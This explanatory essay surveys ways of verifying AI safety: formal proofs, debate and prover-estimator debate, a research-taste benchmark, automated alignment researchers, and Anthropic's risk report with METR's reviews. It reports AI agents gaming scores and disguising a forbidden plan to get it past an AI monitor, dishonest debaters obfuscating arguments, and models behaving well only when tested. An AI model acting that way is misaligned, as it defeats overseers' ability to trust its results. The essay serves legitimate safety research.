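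*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verification (assessing whether a system works as specified) separately from defining the system's purpose. AI has made verification much easier, as Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show. It has helped less with determining what people want from a system or what conditions the system will face.

### The case for proofs about AI systems

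David Dalrymple and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should be responsible for providing evidence that justifies high confidence in an AI system's safety. Their reason is that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical.

Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI system that manages a power grid, the world model might predict the temperature of each line, and the specification might set a limit on it. The verifier would check a proof that the chance of exceeding the limit is below one in a million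 per year. Nobody would need to understand how the AI system chooses its actions.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world, over short periods. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well, so this is less of a problem for a grid than for a chatbot. Proving that a chatbot never harms its users would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how people respond to conversation.

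Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that critics can at least inspect an assumption once somebody has written it down. The dispute has also narrowed since 2024, when writing the proofs looked like a major obstacle, because AI systems can now do much of that work. They can also help write world models, but an overoptimistic model makes a system easier to prove safe, just as a trivial formal statement makes a theorem easier to prove.

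### What a reader can recompute in empirical science

Empirical arguments start from measurements, and a checker that has only the paper can test whether those measurements are consistent with one another. Suppose 20 people rate a treatment with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper gives their average as 3.47. The sum of 20 whole numbers is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers named this the GRIM test. A reader can confirm that an average is impossible without trusting the checker that reported it, just as they can with a counterexample to a theorem.

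A paper that passes can still be wrong. 20 people's answers can average 3.45, but those people may not exist, or they may have guessed which treatment they received. An AI referee that has the data and code can also repeat the analysis, which catches mistakes in calculation but not in how the researchers collected the data. Someone has to repeat the experiment to find those, and unlike rerunning Lean on the same file, this can give an ambiguous result, because a failed repetition may itself have a fault.

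### Debate before a weaker judge

When nobody can formalise an argument, some AI safety researchers hope to assess it by having two AI systems argue about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The judge knows less than either debater, but the debaters narrow their disagreement to one step that the judge can check.

Suppose the cost of a project is the sum of eight products: 14 × 23, 31 × 12, 27 × 18, 45 × 16, 38 × 21, 52 × 13, 29 × 34 and 17 × 46. The correct total is 5,142, but a debater called Alice claims that it is 5,242. Her opponent, Bob, objects, and the debate goes as follows:

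1. Alice splits her total into 1,900 for the first four products and 3,342 for the last four. Bob disputes 3,342.
2. Alice splits 3,342 into 1,474 for the fifth and sixth products and 1,868 for the seventh and eighth. Bob disputes 1,868.
3. Alice splits 1,868 into 1,086 for the seventh product and 782 for the eighth. Bob disputes 1,086.
4. The judge calculates that 29 × 34 is 986 and rules for Bob.

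Alice could have hidden the mistake in a different product, but if the products add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. The judge checked three additions and one multiplication instead of the whole calculation. Each round halves the number of products in dispute, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million products. If Alice's total had been right, Bob's objections would have led to a correct product and he would have lost.

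*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a function from an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

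Experiments with language models have given debate some support. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judge could not read. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. But the answers were in the story, so an honest debater could often find a decisive passage to quote. Research questions are harder, because the honest side may know that an argument is wrong without being able to point to the mistake.

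### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano called this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a question into parts so hard that the honest debater cannot tell which part is false. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem had arisen naturally in earlier experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob runs Rabin's primality test and the number fails, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. Finding out which one could take longer than anyone can wait. If he guesses, and Alice splits the range he picks into ten again each time, the chance that he still has the range containing the factor after three rounds is one in a thousand.

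In this case Bob could show the judge the failed test. There may be no such shortcut in an argument about engineering or economics. If the judge then accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, Alice wins with a false claim. But rejecting long arguments that nobody can fully check makes honest debaters lose too.

An earlier proposal, from 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. In the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would save far less work.

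In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

For the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 90%, since exactly one is false and he does not know which. To win, Alice must point to a probability that is wrong in a particular direction. But she does not know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, and that he needs not much more computation than she uses.

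The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose Alice has a valid argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99%. Each probability is only slightly too low, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. Yet if the steps were independent, there would be only a 37% chance that all 100 hold (0.99¹⁰⁰). If any 90 of the 100 steps were enough, the same probabilities would make the conclusion almost certain.

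Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one where tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts do not affect the conclusion. A program backed by many overlapping tests might qualify, but a long proof in which every lemma is essential probably would not. Without stability, the method tends to reject good arguments, though an honest estimator can still defeat bad ones.

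The result also assumes that a person judges the final narrow question correctly, and that training brings both debaters close to their best strategies. Even then, it guarantees the right answer to almost all questions, so an AI system could still do well on average while answering dishonestly in a few rare, dangerous cases.

The paper's main theorem was wrong in an early version, which defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one part is true given what else is true). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and fixed it by using the probability of each part on its own. They became co-authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

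### Judging research before anyone does it

Debate needs a disagreement that ends in something a person can check. A disagreement about which research project is worth doing may not end that way, since nobody knows for certain until somebody has done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge which AI safety projects are worth doing, treating experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

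Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, many of which it had inferred from real proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To estimate how well people agree, Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with scores from the other pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards.

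The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other work.

With 92 pairs, a judge who tosses a coin will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combine proposals written for different questions, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that this is because models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question when both proposals address the same one.

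Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test is too small to rank them, but it gives no clear sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at mathematics and programming.

The labels are imperfect too. If two researchers each independently choose the better proposal with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For that probability to equal 77%, p must be about 87%, so a model that always chose correctly would match only about 87% of the labels. The labels also record which projects researchers prefer, not which would succeed.

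Tests that use later events as the answer key have a different weakness. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar problems but seldom the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which work came from AI judged the proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A referee who relies on how well a proposal reads would therefore overrate the AI-written ones.

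### Research with a score

AI systems have done much better when they could try an idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

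For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and had to write a short paper describing it. The copy then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could not change the paper once the result was known. Each copy could see what the others had tried.

The score combined three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

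(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. They then took the geometric mean over the tests, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single test. They disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

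The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also helped on a test the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the models improved in almost every case. In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

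Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI researchers, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

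That asymmetry helps explain why these results look so different from those on *TASTE*. Suppose only one idea in 50 works, and a researcher can't predict which. Trying 150 ideas still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), provided there is a good test for whether an idea works. Without a test, the researcher has to choose by judgement alone, as the experienced people in this study had to, and they lost too.

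However, the method depends on how good its tests are. An agent that keeps trying is also searching for flaws in the scoring, as a model does when it trains against a weak grader. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that had to approve it. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from these attempts.

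The 39 cases are only those the monitoring caught. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that confirmed the suspected cases, so they and their reviewer may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They do not claim that the results carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The public tests measure faults people already know about, and there is no test yet for a fault that first appears in a more capable model. They also did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

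### Reviewers who doubted their own methods

A company that argues its AI is safe has to deal with unknown faults as well as measured ones. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

The argument's eight main claims are like the lemmas of a long proof, except that they are about what is likely. One is that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support that claim, including experience with earlier models and the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

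Four such lines can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine several lines at once. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument. The company also included a review of the argument by Claude, but that review is not independent because the argument is about Claude models.

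METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. (Barnes is the same researcher who described obfuscated arguments in 2020.)

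As with Kempe's proof, the conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails. METR's different reason, that the model's capabilities are limited, offers no reassurance about the next, more capable model.

The doubt about methods determines how far the reviewers' agreement should lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that the risk is high, and reviewers would agree with Anthropic 95% of the time if it were low. If they would agree only 10% of the time when the risk was high, their agreement lowers the reader's estimate to about 3%. If they would agree 60% of the time when it was high, the estimate falls only to about 14%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without a set of AI models known to be dangerous.

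Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some non-public examples in it made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions when the company checked the draft before publication.

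METR had more access in a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but seeing extensive private data did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

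Outsiders cannot repeat this assessment the way they can rerun a Lean proof. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what was redacted, but otherwise have to rely on METR's judgement.

Publishing the evidence would help, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outside groups "verifying" safety. A company may report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.
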